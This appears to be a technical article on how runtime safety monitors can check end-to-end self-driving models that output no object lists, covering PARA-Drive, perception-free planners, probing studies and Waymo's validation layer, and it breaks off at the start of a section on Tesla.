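# Monitoring end-to-end driving models that expose no perception output

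## What a perception output lets a monitor check, and how end-to-end driving removes it

A runtime monitor in a self-driving car checks, while the car drives, whether the driving system's output can be trusted. Monitors have traditionally used a perception interface, which is an explicit description of the scene that one part of the software passes to the next. Most often it is a list of detected objects with their positions and speeds. End-to-end driving models are neural networks trained as a whole to turn sensor data into control commands or a planned trajectory (the car's proposed future positions). These models can drive without producing an object list, so researchers and manufacturers have looked for other things a monitor could check.

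A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) will reach a pedestrian in the road 40 m ahead in 2.7 seconds if it doesn't brake. Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 19 m, which leaves 21 m, or 1.4 seconds, for the software to register the pedestrian and begin to brake.

If the software keeps object lists, a monitor can run three simple checks in that time. First, it can compare the list from the camera with the list from the lidar, a laser scanner. Both should contain an object about 40 m ahead. Second, it can compare this frame with the last. After a tenth of a second the car has advanced 1.5 m, so a pedestrian who stands still should now appear at 38.5 m. Third, it can check whether measured speeds are physically possible. If the new list puts the pedestrian at 30 m, the person would have had to move at 85 m/s, so at least one of the two detections is wrong.

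Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, built a monitor called PerSyS from such consistency checks, which compare two outputs that should agree. A check between two sensors fails when one lists an object within the other's field of view and the other has no match. The check is limited to the shared field of view because a front camera, for example, cannot confirm what the lidar finds beside the car. A designer may also let a low-confidence detection pass. The check over time relies on objects either standing still or moving at bounded speed. The group tested PerSyS in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a scenario based on a 2020 crash in Taiwan, with an overturned truck blocking the lane. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of cases, and 14 collisions followed. In clear daylight, every high-severity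 alarm preceded a collision that an emergency stop could have prevented. In rain, 8.5% of those alarms were false because Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. The shares of right and wrong alarms add up to 100% in each condition, so they appear to measure how many alarms were justified, not how many failures raised no alarm.

Suppose the software outputs only a trajectory, such as ten positions and headings for the next five seconds. None of the three checks then works as described. The monitor no longer has two lists to compare, because the network has already merged the sensor data. It can still compare successive trajectories, but a sudden change may be the correct response to a pedestrian who has just stepped out, and a steady plan may be steady because the network missed the pedestrian. It can still check physical limits, but only on the car's own motion, so a smooth path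 at 15 m/s straight through the pedestrian would pass. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same problem for autonomous systems more generally. A monitor needs a formal specification of correct behaviour, but systems that run on learned features often lack the explicit object positions or speeds needed to write one.

### Five designs and what a monitor can read in each

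Many influential end-to-end driving models keep intermediate, structured representations of the scene, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The survey distinguishes perception tasks that engineers use only during training from outputs that remain visible while the car drives, and a runtime monitor can use only the visible outputs.

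The older modular pipeline has separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control, and its monitor can read every message between them. *EvoEye* (2026), a monitoring system, still uses perception outputs, predicted trajectories, plans and control commands. The three checks apply to this modular design. According to Guan and colleagues, its drawback is that each hand-over between components can discard information the planner would have needed.

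UniAD and VAD, two widely used research models from 2023, keep perception stages inside one jointly trained network. UniAD runs detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction (which parts of space are filled) ahead of the planner, and VAD represents roads and road users as vectors. A monitor can read decoded objects and map elements, so the comparison over time and the speed check still work. The standard versions of both models take only camera images, which rules out the comparison between different kinds of sensor. The stages also pass one another internal features, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The boxes a monitor reads are decoded from these features, so the planner may be using information that the boxes leave out.

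Other models produce perception outputs that the planner does not take as input. A perception head is a small network that decodes objects, maps or occupancy from a larger model's internal features. PARA-Drive runs such heads in parallel with planning. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model with one external module that decodes objects, occupancy and map, and another that produces the trajectory. A monitor can read the decoded scene description and check it for contradictions. But the planner does not use that description to produce the trajectory, so a correct description is weaker evidence about the plan than it would be in a pipeline.

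Perception-free models have no such output. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines them as methods that map images directly to future trajectories without explicit perception outputs such as detection, segmentation or occupancy. The term describes the model's output, and information about the pedestrian still has to reach the planner. In NTR, which stands for Neural Token Reconstruction, the paper's training method, the network divides each camera image into 2,940 patches and compresses them into only 16 scene tokens, each a vector of internal features. With four cameras, the planner receives 64 tokens and nothing else from the images.

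A pedestrian 40 m ahead covers only a few image patches, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *GGDriver* that compressing the patches into 64 tokens easily loses such small cues. A monitor can read all 64 tokens, but they have no labels and can be very similar to each other. When Li and colleagues trained the planner on trajectories and scores alone, the 16 tokens of a camera had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Their method reduced this to 0.41, which gives the planner more varied information but still gives a monitor nothing to match against a lidar return.

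These models do output more than the chosen path. *Driving on Registers*, by Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, introduced DrivoR, the planner that both NTR and GGDriver build on. DrivoR proposes 64 candidate trajectories and predicts six sub-scores for each, including collision, time to collision and whether the car stays on drivable ground. A monitor could treat a poor collision score as a warning, but the score doesn't identify what the car would hit. Worse, the scoring network uses the same 64 tokens as the network that proposes the trajectories, so if a pedestrian is lost in the compression, both networks miss them. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly redundant components fail together.

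GGDriver reduces this exposure. Its scorer rereads the full-resolution patches along each candidate's path, on average about 8 of 64 image blocks. This change alone raised the score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, from 88.2 to 92.6. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that anything outside all the candidate paths is still represented only by the coarse tokens. That could include a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

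Vision-language-action (VLA) models take images and text as input and output actions, often with written reasoning. A monitor can read a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" and test whether the trajectory slows down. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) treats the written reasoning as a candidate specification for such tests. However, the reasoning may be wrong about the scene and, as Guan and colleagues caution, may not reflect how the model arrived at the trajectory.

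### Where perception-free driving stands

Sun and colleagues give three practical reasons for developers to drop perception labels: the labels are expensive, they tie a model to one dataset's sensors and categories, and they shape its features around what annotators chose to mark. Dropping them also seems to lower benchmark scores much less than it used to. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) finds that a planner can do comparably well without perception supervision if its training aligns its features with those of a suitable pretrained vision model. On NAVSIM, GGDriver scores 94.2. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only planner whose perception training uses no detection, segmentation, lane or depth labels, scores 94.8, the same as the human drivers in the recordings.

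NAVSIM calculates that total by multiplying a collision score and a drivable-area score by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The human drivers lose points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.5, and they score 100 on collisions. GGDriver scores 91.5 on progress and 98.9 on collisions. Its total is close to the human total partly because it makes more progress. A monitor is meant to catch the collisions behind the 1.1 points it loses.

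NAVSIM also doesn't let the model drive. It is a form of open-loop test, which scores plans against recorded drives. If a planner brakes half a second late for the pedestrian, the next recorded frame still shows the view from the human driver's position, so the delay never accumulates. NAVSIM improves on measuring distance from the human path by calculating what the plan would have led to over four seconds, but other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. In a closed-loop test, the plans move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the model has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes, GGDriver succeeds on 45% and UniAD on 16%, so keeping perception stages doesn't guarantee better driving.

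Guan and colleagues conclude that formal verification of end-to-end driving policies is far less developed than benchmarking, and that the public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results, with little that could serve as a safety certificate. Li and colleagues put NTR in a real car, but they call the drives a deployment validation, not a statistical safety evaluation, and say that closed-loop safety in rare situations remains to be established. Although NTR's planner needs no perception output, the car had a second chip that ran a separate perception model for visualisation and monitoring. That model's output had no influence on the planner.

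### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can miss a failure and let the car drive on towards a pedestrian, or raise a false alarm and make the car brake hard when the road ahead is empty and there is traffic behind. Most monitors output a risk score, and the engineer chooses the threshold above which the car reacts. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms.

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but a high value can still leave many failures undetected. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained small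 networks to predict when VAD's plan would fail. They counted a plan as a failure if it deviated from the human driver's path by more than 2 m on average or introduced a collision. By this definition, 1,606 of the 5,119 recorded frames were failures. A monitor that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned trajectory reached an AUROC of 0.90. When it rejected the riskiest fifth of frames, 17% of the remaining frames were still failures. It caught roughly 910 failures, missed 700 and raised 115 false alarms.

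The definition of failure matters at least as much as the monitor. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as a plan that would bring the car within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian, the same kind of monitor fell to 0.70, and one that used VAD's internal planning features did no better. Much of the 0.90 therefore reflects an ability to predict disagreement with a human driver. Predicting a near miss is harder, and it is closer to what a safety monitor is supposed to do.

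All of these results are open-loop, so they can show that a monitor would have raised an alarm at the right moment, but not that the alarm would have helped. Whether it helps depends on the fallback, the manoeuvre or controller that takes over when the monitor rejects a plan, and only a closed-loop test includes the fallback.

A high detection rate is also not a guarantee. Engineers often divide the safety argument for a whole system into assume-guarantee contracts, each stating that a component guarantees a property as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. A planner's contract might state that it never steers the car within 2 m of a listed pedestrian, assuming that the list contains everyone within 60 m and places each person to within half a metre. The perception component then has to guarantee that list, and separate teams can work on the planner and the perception component.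 The three checks provide evidence at runtime that the assumption still holds. A perception-free model outputs no such list, so the assumption has nothing to refer to.

### Three questions

End-to-end designs separate three questions: whether the scene description is right, whether the plan used it, and whether the plan is safe. These questions are closely linked in a modular pipeline, where it is easy to treat them as the single question of whether the car is safe.

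The three checks test only whether the description is right. That is very useful in a pipeline, because the planner learns of the pedestrian only from the list. With a parallel perception head, the planner may not use the head's output. The head may correctly report a pedestrian at 40 m while the planner, working from other features, continues at 15 m/s. The written reasons of a VLA model have the same weakness, since its plan may not depend on them.

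A car can be safe even when its perception is wrong. If it misses a pedestrian while stopping for a red light, it may pose no danger to them, and a monitor that checked only the plan would find nothing wrong until the light changed. Guan and colleagues also note that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe final action. For example, a planner can have the pedestrian's correct position and still brake too late. A monitor can check whether the finished trajectory is safe without determining how the model arrived at it, but it still needs the pedestrian's position, which the trajectory does not contain.

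## PARA-Drive: perception heads that the planner does not use

In 2024, leading end-to-end models such as UniAD passed information through several perception stages before it reached the planner. That year, in *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues at NVIDIA removed and added the connections between stages one at a time to see which improved the plan. Hardly any did, so they built a model that runs perception and planning side by side. PARA-Drive can produce an object list for a monitor, but the planner does not use it.

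The model first turns camera images into internal bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, which are arranged on a grid seen from above the car. A pedestrian 40 m ahead should affect the features in the matching part of the grid. The model also keeps one earlier grid in memory, which helps it detect movement.

Four heads then read the grid in parallel. The mapping head marks road boundaries, lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and drivable ground. The motion head detects and tracks road users and predicts their paths, and the occupancy head predicts which parts of the grid those road users will fill. The planning head produces the car's own trajectory. Each head has its own queries, learned vectors that collect relevant information from the grid. The planning head combines its query with a driving command such as "turn left", and a small network converts the result into the car's future positions.

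All four heads run together during training, which uses each head's errors to adjust the network that produces the grid. After training, the planning head needs only the grid, the command and, optionally, data on the car's own motion. The car can therefore switch off the other three heads, or run them at a lower rate for safety checks, explanations or a display. With all three off, PARA-Drive ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. However, a monitor that relies on these heads then gets their output less often or not at all. If the motion head runs twice a second, for example, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between object lists.

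### What the planner needs from perception

Weng and colleagues compared designs on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. Their main safety measure was the average collision rate, the share of planned positions over the next three seconds that would overlap another road user. They first had to fix the version used for UniAD, which divided the ground into half-metre cells and ignored which way the car was pointing, so even the recorded human drives appeared to collide in 0.38% of cases. It also left out pedestrians. After they corrected the geometry, the human drives had no collisions and UniAD's rate was 0.08%, which rose to 0.40% when they added pedestrians.

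On the corrected measure, PARA-Drive has an average collision rate of 0.17%. Its lead over UniAD almost disappears in the 686 frames in which the car turns or changes lane, where its rate is 0.14% and UniAD's is 0.15%. Three seconds ahead, each model collides in about five of those frames. These results are reasonable evidence that a parallel planner does as well as UniAD, but weak evidence that it is safer.

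To find out what information the planner needs, PARA-Drive cut it off from the BEV features and gave it one substitute at a time. The planner collided in 5.88% of cases when given only the driving command, 0.97% when given the boxes that the motion head decodes, and 0.14% when given the internal queries from which the head decodes those boxes. The version that kept the BEV features collided in 0.13%. The finished map and occupancy grid were also much worse inputs than the queries behind them. Part of the gap between boxes and queries may come from the road layout, which queries can pick up from the BEV features but boxes do not describe. A monitor that reads only boxes has much less information than a good planner uses.

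PARA-Drive then let the planner read only the BEV features and left out one perception task at a time during training. The collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64% without occupancy training and to 0.60% without motion training. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the car strayed from its lane in 3.0% of cases instead of 1.2%. The tasks partly replace one another, since the model without occupancy training collided in only 0.14% of cases when the planner could also read the motion head's queries.

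Perception training therefore shapes the features, but the heads do not affect the plan at run time. If the features encode a pedestrian that the motion head fails to detect, the trajectory is the same as if the head had detected the pedestrian.

### Closed-loop evidence and later designs

Weng and colleagues tested PARA-Drive only open-loop. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues later removed modules from UniAD and VAD in closed-loop simulation, where traffic keeps moving while the model computes. They measured a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for violations. Removing motion prediction lowered VAD's score from 31.9 to 19.7, but UniAD's only from 30.7 to 28.8. Removing occupancy prediction as well lowered UniAD's score to 17.2.

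The result shows that engineers cannot assume the heads can be switched off in other designs. It does not show that PARA-Drive needs its heads while driving, because these planners, unlike PARA-Drive's, read the output of the other modules. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from PARA-Drive's results to open-loop measures, which capture little of how road users react to one another.

By contrast, removing only the occupancy module raised UniAD's score to 35.9. When this module predicts a possible collision, UniAD runs an extra step that bends the trajectory away from the occupied area. The step takes more than 150 ms, during which a car at 15 m/s travels over 2 m, and it tends to run when there is an obstacle ahead. Weng and colleagues had already found that the step produced zigzag paths near groups of objects, and that UniAD's open-loop collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16% without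 it. A monitor that corrects plans inside the driving loop can also add delay and make trajectories worse.

Some later models brought perception and planning closer together again. *MAP* (2025) runs its planner in parallel with the mapping module, as PARA-Drive does, but also uses a query built from map features to predict the trajectory. VeteranAD, the model in *Perception in Plan* (2025), uses possible trajectories to collect information directly from the scene features. *Perception in Plan* argues that the main difficulty is now connecting good features to the plan rather than extracting them.

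The training method in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* uses extra heads to align the planner's features with those of a pretrained vision model, then discards the heads before the car drives. This saves computation but leaves no head outputs for a monitor to read. Waymo, by contrast, has kept object outputs in its driving model.

### Checking the plan against the decoded objects

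The obvious check with a parallel head is to move an outline of the car along the planned trajectory and test whether it overlaps any decoded object. Suppose the car plans to continue at 15 m/s and the motion head lists a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead. The outline reaches the pedestrian within 2.7 seconds, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor has to check the whole path. If the trajectory consists of positions half a second apart, two of them lie at 37.5 m and 45 m. A car 4 m long then ends at 39.5 m in the first position and starts at 43 m in the second, so a monitor that checks only the listed positions finds no overlap with the pedestrian.

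The check works or fails depending on whether the shared features contain information about the pedestrian and whether the planner uses such information, meaning that it would brake if the features showed a pedestrian in the car's path. The table assumes that the car is heading for the pedestrian, nothing else makes it slow down, and the head decodes everything the features contain.

| Do the features contain the pedestrian? | Does the planner use such information? | Planned trajectory | Decoded object list | Result of the check |
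|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Pedestrian at 40 m | No alarm, correctly |
| Yes | No | Continues | Pedestrian at 40 m | Alarm: the fault is caught |
| No | Yes | Continues | Empty | No alarm: the fault is missed |
| No | No | Continues | Empty | No alarm: the fault is missed |

The check detects when the planner fails to respond to a pedestrian who is represented in the features. Monitoring only the object list would miss this fault, because the list is correct, and so would monitoring only the trajectory.

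If the pedestrian is missing from the features, the head cannot detect them and the planner cannot brake for them. The empty list is consistent with the unchanged speed, so the check passes. This is a common-cause failure, so adding more heads to the same features does not help. The cases in the last two rows look identical from inside the car, but they need different repairs. Better features would be enough only if the planner already responds to pedestrians.

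Real heads also make mistakes of their own. On nuScenes object detection, the standard version of PARA-Drive reaches a mean average precision of 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The check misses any pedestrian whom the features represent but the head overlooks, and the monitor may stop the car unnecessarily if the head reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

*CoSel* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, uses a more elaborate form of the check. It tests each of the planner's candidate trajectories against every road user in the scene, once for a car that keeps going and once for a car that brakes to a standstill. It then drives the acceptable candidate closest to the planner's choice. *CoSel* takes its candidates from before the planner's final scoring round, because a planner that does not detect a hazard can discard the trajectory that would have avoided it. The monitor therefore needs access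 to the rejected plans and knowledge of the hazard from a source other than the planner.

### Good scores without looking at the road

The second row of the table matters because a planner may not use what its features contain. It can score well on the standard tests without using the scene at all. AD-MLP is a small network that receives the car's own motion and past path but no camera images. When Weng and colleagues rebuilt it, its average collision rate on nuScenes was 0.20%, half of UniAD's.

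In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues also removed the past path. Their model Ego-MLP's only inputs are the driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, the last three of which researchers call ego status. Its trajectories were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 m for VAD with all its cameras. The collision rates were also close, at 0.37% for Ego-MLP and 0.33% for VAD.

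This is possible because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where keeping the current speed is usually a good prediction of what the human did. The car also very rarely has to brake for an obstacle standing in its path, because human drivers avoid such situations. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) searched nuScenes for frames in which a moving car was still approaching such an obstacle at speed, and found only a handful.

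The lack of perception shows in more demanding tests. In turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate rises to 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive. Ego-MLP's paths also hit the edge of the road more often than UniAD's, in 2.9% of cases compared with 1.6%.

A blind network shows that the test is too easy but not that a model with cameras ignores them, so Li and colleagues disturbed VAD's inputs. Simulated snow cut its mapping accuracy from 47.0 to 29.4 points, but the collision rate hardly changed and the average distance from the human path grew by only 8 cm. With blank images, perception failed completely and the plan still changed little. When the group instead set VAD's speed input to 100 m/s, the planned trajectories became absurd.

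With blank images, checking the plan against decoded objects would be useless, because the list would contain no objects for the plan to collide with. The older consistency checks, which compare the list with lidar or with the previous frame, would detect that every object had vanished. Heads that have no influence on the plan can therefore still reveal that the cameras or the shared features have failed.

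Designers can weaken the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces it in VAD to where the network mixes the car's own motion into the BEV features, and proposes a model that combines the two later. PARA-Drive seems less dependent on ego status, since adding it lowers the collision rate only from 0.17% to 0.13%. Newer models can also have this problem. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models a false value for the car's speed along with the camera images. The models largely followed the false value, and their answers about speed became worse than random guesses.

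### Attaching heads to a frozen model

Many driving models come without usable perception heads, but engineers can add them later. They freeze the model's weights and run it on scenes where they know the position of every object. They save the model's internal features and train a small head to predict the objects from them. On the road, the head reads a copy of the features and its output does not feed back into the model, so the planned trajectory does not change.

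Sometimes the heads already exist. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used AutoMoT, a VLA model that takes frozen camera and lidar features from an older driving model, TransFuser++. TransFuser++ has heads that detect objects and label the ground as seen from above. *ROSE-Drive* took these heads from the same saved weights as the features and applied them to the features AutoMoT was already computing. The heads needed no new training because they and the features came from one network.

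ROSE-Drive then combines the decoded objects with tracking and lidar points. Each entry in the resulting scene description has a time and a status, such as valid, unknown, out of date or inconsistent. Areas the sensors have not covered count as unknown, not free. A safety filter checks every driving command against the tracked objects and against the lidar points along the car's path, and it can brake. The lidar check matters for the last two rows of the table because a pedestrian missing from the shared features may still reflect the laser, and the filter can react without a decoded box.

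This approach was not available for SimLingo, another model in the study, which uses only cameras. Huang and colleagues instead gave the system a separate camera and lidar perception module and left SimLingo's inputs unchanged. Heads on AutoMoT's features show what information reaches its planner, but they share its blind spots. A separate module has a better chance of finding a pedestrian whom SimLingo has missed, though it reveals nothing about SimLingo's features.

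Checking alone helped only slightly. Huang and colleagues tested 62 simulated routes, including 18 they chose because AutoMoT handled them badly. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 routes, and adding perception and the safety filter raised that to 41. The full ROSE-Drive system, which can also take over steering or speed to merge or pass an obstacle, succeeded on 60. Success includes finishing the route, and a filter that mainly slows the car down cannot get it past a blocked lane. Each configuration was run only once, so the difference between 39 and 41 could be chance.

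A newly trained head can also miss information that the model's features contain, so its failure to detect something does not prove that the information is missing. Cercola and colleagues found this in Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA VLA model. They trained two small readouts on the same frozen image features to detect an obstacle in the car's path and estimate its distance. At simulated sites not used in training, a readout that first averaged the features over the image detected 55% of the obstacles, while one that kept each feature's position in the image detected 81%.

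The readouts then failed when the group moved to a simulator that renders images differently. Retraining them on the new images restored much of their accuracy, which suggests that the features were still informative and the problem lay in the readouts. Even after retraining, they distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones, so a monitor that relied on them would raise false alarms when the car follows ordinary traffic.

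### Why decoding does not prove use

If a head can detect the pedestrian from the features, the features contain that information, but the planner may not act on it. The head and the planner have different weights and can use different parts of the same features. For example, a camera network may represent shop signs, and a suitable head could read them even though the planner does not need them. Learned risk monitors, which predict a collision directly from internal features, have the same problem.

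Researchers often use a linear probe, the simplest kind of head, to find out what a network represents. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies such probes to a driving model's predictions about surrounding vehicles and to its plan. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) passes the features from each layer of a driving model through the model's own frozen planner, rather than a trained probe, and examines the resulting trajectory. This shows how well the planner can use each layer's features, but not which object in the scene affected the trajectory.

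To answer that, an experimenter has to change the object and see whether the plan changes. Cercola and colleagues built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They define the obstacle's influence as

Δ = D(q₁, q₀),

where q₁ and q₀ are the distributions of trajectories that the model generates with and without the obstacle, and D measures the difference between them. The car's own motion is the same in both. If Δ is close to zero, the planner is not using the obstacle, however easily a probe can find it.

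A linear probe on Alpamayo's features separated scenes with an obstacle from those without almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet 58% of the planned trajectories hit the obstacle, including at least some in every scene where it was 8 to 12 m away. The obstacle did affect the plans, since most of those at 8 m braked almost to a stop, but too late. In a separate test on real driving clips, removing the car's own recent motion from the model's input changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

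Another possible explanation was that the trajectory generator could not produce a hard stop. The group tested this by giving it the obstacle's exact position and steering the trajectory away from it during generation, without changing any weights. The share of plans that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%, and all the remaining hits were at 8 m, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. The model could brake in time, and its features contained the obstacle, but the connection between the two was too weak. This failure is the second row of the table, and checking the plan against decoded objects would catch it.

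An experimenter can also intervene inside the network. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET* with SparseDrive, whose planner reads a separate set of features for each detected road user. They set one road user's features to zero, ran the planning head again and measured how far the trajectory moved. Across 81 nuScenes frames, road users who could physically affect the car had on average 9.5 times as much influence as those who could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant road user had as much influence as a relevant one.

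An average can therefore hide the frames that matter to a monitor. So can the standard open-loop measures, which changed by less than 0.1 m when Guo and colleagues removed the irrelevant objects that the planner relied on. Their test also needs a detected object to delete, so it cannot reveal that a pedestrian is missing from the features. The test is harder to apply to PARA-Drive, whose planner reads a grid that has no separate entry for a pedestrian. An experimenter would have to alter part of the grid, which might also change how it encodes the kerb or the lane marking.

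Another option is to alter features in a chosen direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) splits the features of a simple single-camera planner into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. Turning individual components up or down changed the planned braking, curvature or sideways position steadily and predictably. This shows that the planner responds to those components, but not that a real pedestrian would activate them strongly enough to stop the car.

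The best direction for decoding can even be the wrong one for control. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, using a simulated robot arm that puts mugs on plates. A probe could read the mugs' positions quite well. But when the researchers pushed the features along the probe's direction for moving a white mug closer to its plate, the mug typically ended up about 11 mm further away. A direction calculated through the model's own action network moved it about 12 mm closer.

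A model can also use a piece of information in some situations but not in others. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that the written instruction could be decoded from inside every robot model studied, although it often had little effect on behaviour. With an empty instruction, one model's success rate fell only from 88% to 62% on a set of tasks where the scene gave good clues to the goal, but from 90% to 6% on another set where the same scene allowed several goals. A driving planner's use of perception features could vary in the same way, so an intervention test with parked cars in daylight would not show whether the planner uses the features of a pedestrian at night.

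## Waymo and Tesla: how much structure to keep inside the driving model

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel and train their driving models end to end. Waymo's model outputs objects and road layout while the car drives, and a separate component checks every planned trajectory. Tesla can decode similar outputs from its model but presents them mainly as tools for its engineers.

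The label "end-to-end" hides this difference. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses it to describe a training method that adjusts every part of the network to reduce errors in the final plan. A network trained this way can still have modules, and engineers can still read what passes between them.

### Waymo's driving model

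Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a model with three parts. One is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, semantic information about them, and embeddings, which are internal features. For the pedestrian 40 m ahead, it should output an object at that position and features that describe the person in ways no engineer specified.

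A driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini to handle rare scenes, runs alongside the encoder. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes may be clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

The third part, the World Decoder, receives the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a map, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The cars run smaller models with the same structure, which Waymo trains to imitate this large one. A separate onboard validation layer then verifies the trajectories.

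In a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained why Waymo keeps objects in its driving model. He said that objects, roads, signs and speed limits don't capture everything needed for driving, but what they do capture is correct, and including them does not limit what the model can learn. They let Waymo simulate traffic without generating every pixel, score driving behaviour, and add real-time safety checks. Dolgov said a model that maps pixels directly to trajectories drives well in ordinary conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

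The objects also help engineers test the system before the car goes on the road. Understanding AI points out that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the encoder finds all of it. This restores part of the old division of labour, since one team can test perception without testing the planner. The check doesn't show that the planner uses what the encoder finds, and PARA-Drive's parallel heads don't show this either.

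Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the validation layer as independent and AI-based. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post and runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios notes that the standards Waymo is promoting also favour Waymo, which has been testing for many more years than most rivals.

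### How independent is the validation layer?

An independent layer could have its own software, training data, sensor processing or computer. Each protects against different faults, and Waymo doesn't say which it means.

The question matters most for collisions. The layer can check braking and cornering limits from the trajectory alone, but it needs the positions of other road users to check for a collision, and the colour of the traffic light to check whether the car would run a red. If it gets this information from the encoder and the encoder misses a pedestrian, the planner and the layer both miss the pedestrian, which is a common-cause failure.

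Waymo's description suggests at least some sharing. In the December account, Waymo lists safety validation during driving among the uses of the model's own objects and road elements. The same decoder generates the trajectories and the validation signals. Waymo doesn't say what those signals contain or whether the separate layer relies on them. If they include the decoder's estimate of collision risk, they have the same weakness as DrivoR's collision score. The layer could still catch a planner that ignores a pedestrian on the object list.

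The embeddings cause a subtler problem, because a plan can depend on information that the object list lacks. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo represents each object as a learned vector, as in a Waymo research paper from 2024, and that a pedestrian's vector might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. Suppose a person's posture indicates that they are about to step off the pavement, and the planner moves over the centre line to leave room. A layer that has only the person's position and speed could reject this better plan because nothing in its data justifies crossing the line. If the planner instead ignored the person's posture and drove close by, the layer would approve the plan because the person is standing still. Similarly, if the warning about the burning vehicle reaches only the decoder, a layer that checks lanes and free space would approve driving past the fire.

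Waymo's main model also doesn't provide the older check between sensors. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that Waymo combines camera, radar and lidar data into one joint estimate of the scene, rather than making a separate estimate from each sensor and comparing them. He described a case in San Francisco in which the car detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus because faint lidar reflections from the person's feet passed under the bus. A monitor that required the cameras to confirm every object would have treated this correct detection as an error. A validation layer could still test the joint estimate by processing the raw lidar points itself, as ROSE-Drive's safety filter does. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz go further and use a whole second driving stack as the check. Waymo may do something similar, but it hasn't said so.

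The words "hard" and "AI-based" are also in tension. Waymo says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A rule against entering a pedestrian's path may be absolute, but if a learned model judges whether a trajectory breaks it, that judgement can be wrong.

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computing system to two independent engines, which normally share the work and can each take over if the other has a fault. This protects the car against a broken chip, but not against a model that misses a pedestrian. Waymo doesn't say which hardware runs the validation layer.

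Waymo tests the driving model with a simulator and a Critic, a model that searches drives for bad behaviour. Both derive from the same foundation model as the driving model. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". If the foundation model rarely recognises a person lying in the road, all three could inherit that weakness. Waymo says it combines several evaluation methods with expert human judgement, which may catch some of these cases.

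In its two accounts, Waymo doesn't say what inputs the layer uses, what share of trajectories it rejects or what share of dangerous ones it lets through. Nor does it say what the car does after a rejection, for example whether it takes another candidate trajectory, brakes or pulls over. Without those two rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the layer catches most of the planner's dangerous mistakes or very few.

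### Why Tesla gave up its modules

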